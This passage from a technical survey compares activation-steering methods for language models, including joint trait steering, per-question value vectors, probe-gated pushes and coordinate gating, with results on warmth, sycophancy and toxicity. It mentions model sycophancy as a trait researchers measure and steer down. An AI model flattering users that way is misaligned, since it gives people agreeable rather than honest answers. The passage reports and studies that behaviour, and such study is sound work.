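Setting both amounts together cut interference by 45% for the similar directions, but by 61% for the perpendicular pair, which had almost no overlap to correct. So most of the improvement seems to come from setting the amounts rather than from separating the directions. Setting them one after the other did slightly better, averaging 0.67 over the two orders. The advantage of the joint method is that neither trait is set first and then partly overwritten.

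On Qwen3-8B, the researchers measured how far each method could move one trait while the other was held at its low or high setting. The results were mixed. With the other trait low, the joint method moved the first by 0.69, compared with 0.54 for adding vectors. With the other trait high, the joint method moved the first by only 0.38, compared with 0.62 for adding vectors.

Warmth and sycophancy, the pair that motivated the work, also separated only partly. Without steering, Llama preferred the warm answer 61.5% of the time. Steering it away from sycophancy lowered this to 26.5%. Also adding a warmth vector raised it to 30%, while the joint method raised it to 43% at the same level of sycophancy. Some of the remaining overlap may come from the data, because reply length still helped predict the warmth label. None of the traits was a cultural value, but the method could be tried unchanged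 on the two survey axes.

### Choosing value vectors for each question

Poole and Jahanbakhsh's method addresses both the shortage of dimensions and the effect of context. They built a vector in Llama-3.1-8B for each of the 19 values. When a user asks for advice, another language model rates each value's relevance to the question as 0, 0.5 or 1. The method multiplies the rating by the user's priority for that value, measured relative to the user's average, and adds the vectors for the two values with the highest products.

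For example, a user might have priorities of 1.2 for security, 0.4 for benevolence and −0.5 for tradition. If the relevance ratings are 0.5, 1 and 1, the products are 0.6, 0.4 and −0.5, so the method adds the vectors for security and benevolence. A question about a different subject could lead to a different pair.

The researchers had a language model rate the values expressed in each reply, then calculated the rank correlation between these ratings and the user's priorities. They also had a model score how well the reasoning supported the advice.

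| Method | Match with user's priorities | Logical quality (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0.131 | 4.00 |
| Full value profile in prompt | 0.292 | 3.64 |
| Two value vectors | 0.336 | 3.46 |
| Two values in prompt | 0.372 | 3.81 |
| Two vectors and prompt | 0.478 | 3.16 |
| Fine-tuning and prompt | 0.522 | 3.41 |

The vectors clearly added something that the prompt didn't, though they reduced logical quality somewhat. But Poole and Jahanbakhsh did not test one fixed vector per user, so their results don't show how much of the benefit came from having 19 vectors and how much came from choosing two for each question.

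The prompt that named only the values relevant to the question gave a better match than the one with the full profile, but it also specified which of those values the model should give less weight. Without that instruction, the shorter prompt scored 0.295 in a smaller test, almost the same as the full profile. Selecting the relevant values may therefore have contributed little by itself.

Adding more than two vectors tended to dilute the effect of each and risked making the text less coherent. Poole and Jahanbakhsh warn that vectors for opposing values could also cancel each other out. But vectors can dilute each other even when they don't conflict. If several perpendicular vectors of equal length dominate an activation and the next layer rescales it to length one, each vector contributes 0.71 if there are two and 0.58 if there are three. Using more vectors lets an engineer control more dimensions,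 but with less effect on each.

The human evidence is also limited, because people did not rate replies steered with vectors. They rated the presence of two values at 4.62 out of 6 in replies written with those values in the prompt, compared with 4.44 for the unmodified model. Values such as power and achievement were the hardest to produce under every method, and Jin and colleagues also had less success with power. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that such values conflict with the model's cautious, prosocial defaults. That would be a separate obstacle from dimensions, interference or context.

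### Changing the push with the input

Other methods keep one vector for each concept but vary when and how strongly they add it. Jin and colleagues use a separate text classifier as a gate, which allows steering only if the question concerns the target value. When the gate is open, they calculate the smallest push that makes their linear probe detect the value with a chosen probability P₀. With probe weights w and constant b, the distance to move along the probe's direction is

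ε = (log(P₀ / (1 − P₀)) − w·h − b) / |w|

Suppose w has length 2 and P₀ is 0.95, so the logarithm is 2.94. An activation with a probe score of −1 needs a push of 1.97, one with a score of 2 needs a push of 0.47, and one with a score above 2.94 gets no push.

On four MMLU subjects unrelated to the target values, Llama 2 7B Chat scored 0.476 without steering. Steering without the gate lowered this to 0.272, close to guessing, while the gate kept it at 0.455. The gate thus solves much of one context problem, interference with questions that need no steering, but it doesn't change the number of dimensions. Jin and colleagues controlled one value at a time, and in preliminary experiments they had trouble giving several values the right weights.

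Their work also shows how flaws in the data can be mistaken for properties of the concept. When they simply asked GPT-4o for examples of security, the positive texts often mentioned digital or financial matters and the negative texts rarely did, so a vector built from these texts would partly represent those topics. Matching the contexts of the positive and negative texts removed most of this difference without adding any dimensions.

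Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, make the decision separately for every token. At each layer, they train a classifier to distinguish texts that show the unwanted behaviour from control texts that steering should leave alone. The classifier gives a number g between 0 and 1, and a steering vector v then has the effect

h' = h + αg(h)v

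An insult might get almost the full push and a neutral word almost none. Both pushes are still in the same direction, so this method also addresses context rather than a lack of dimensions.

*GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) goes further by gating each coordinate of the activation. The method first excludes coordinates whose values don't reliably distinguish the unwanted behaviour from the desired one. At each token, it then changes a remaining coordinate only if its current value is more typical of the unwanted behaviour. With v = (3, 4, 0), for instance, it adds (3, 0, 0) if only the first coordinate needs changing and (0, 4, 0) if only the second does. One stored vector can therefore produce changes that span a plane, so GAPS is a real exception to the premise that a stored vector moves every activation along one line.

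Without steering, 6.52% of Gemma-3 4B's continuations were toxic. The token-level gate of Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues reduced this to 3.52%. Gating individual coordinates as well reduced it to 0.48%, within the same limit on lost capability. Fereidouni and colleagues attribute most of the additional gain to checking each coordinate's current value. The improvement may come from avoiding unnecessary changes, so it doesn't prove that toxicity needs several dimensions.

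These gates would only partly correct a model that is too individualist about family life and too collectivist about work. A gate between 0 and 1 can switch off a push towards collectivism when the question is about work, but it can't reverse the push. Setting every text to the same level along the direction, as Ogasawara and colleagues do, would make advice about family more collectivist and advice about work more individualist. But people in the target country may themselves be more collectivist at home than at work, and using a single level would erase that difference.
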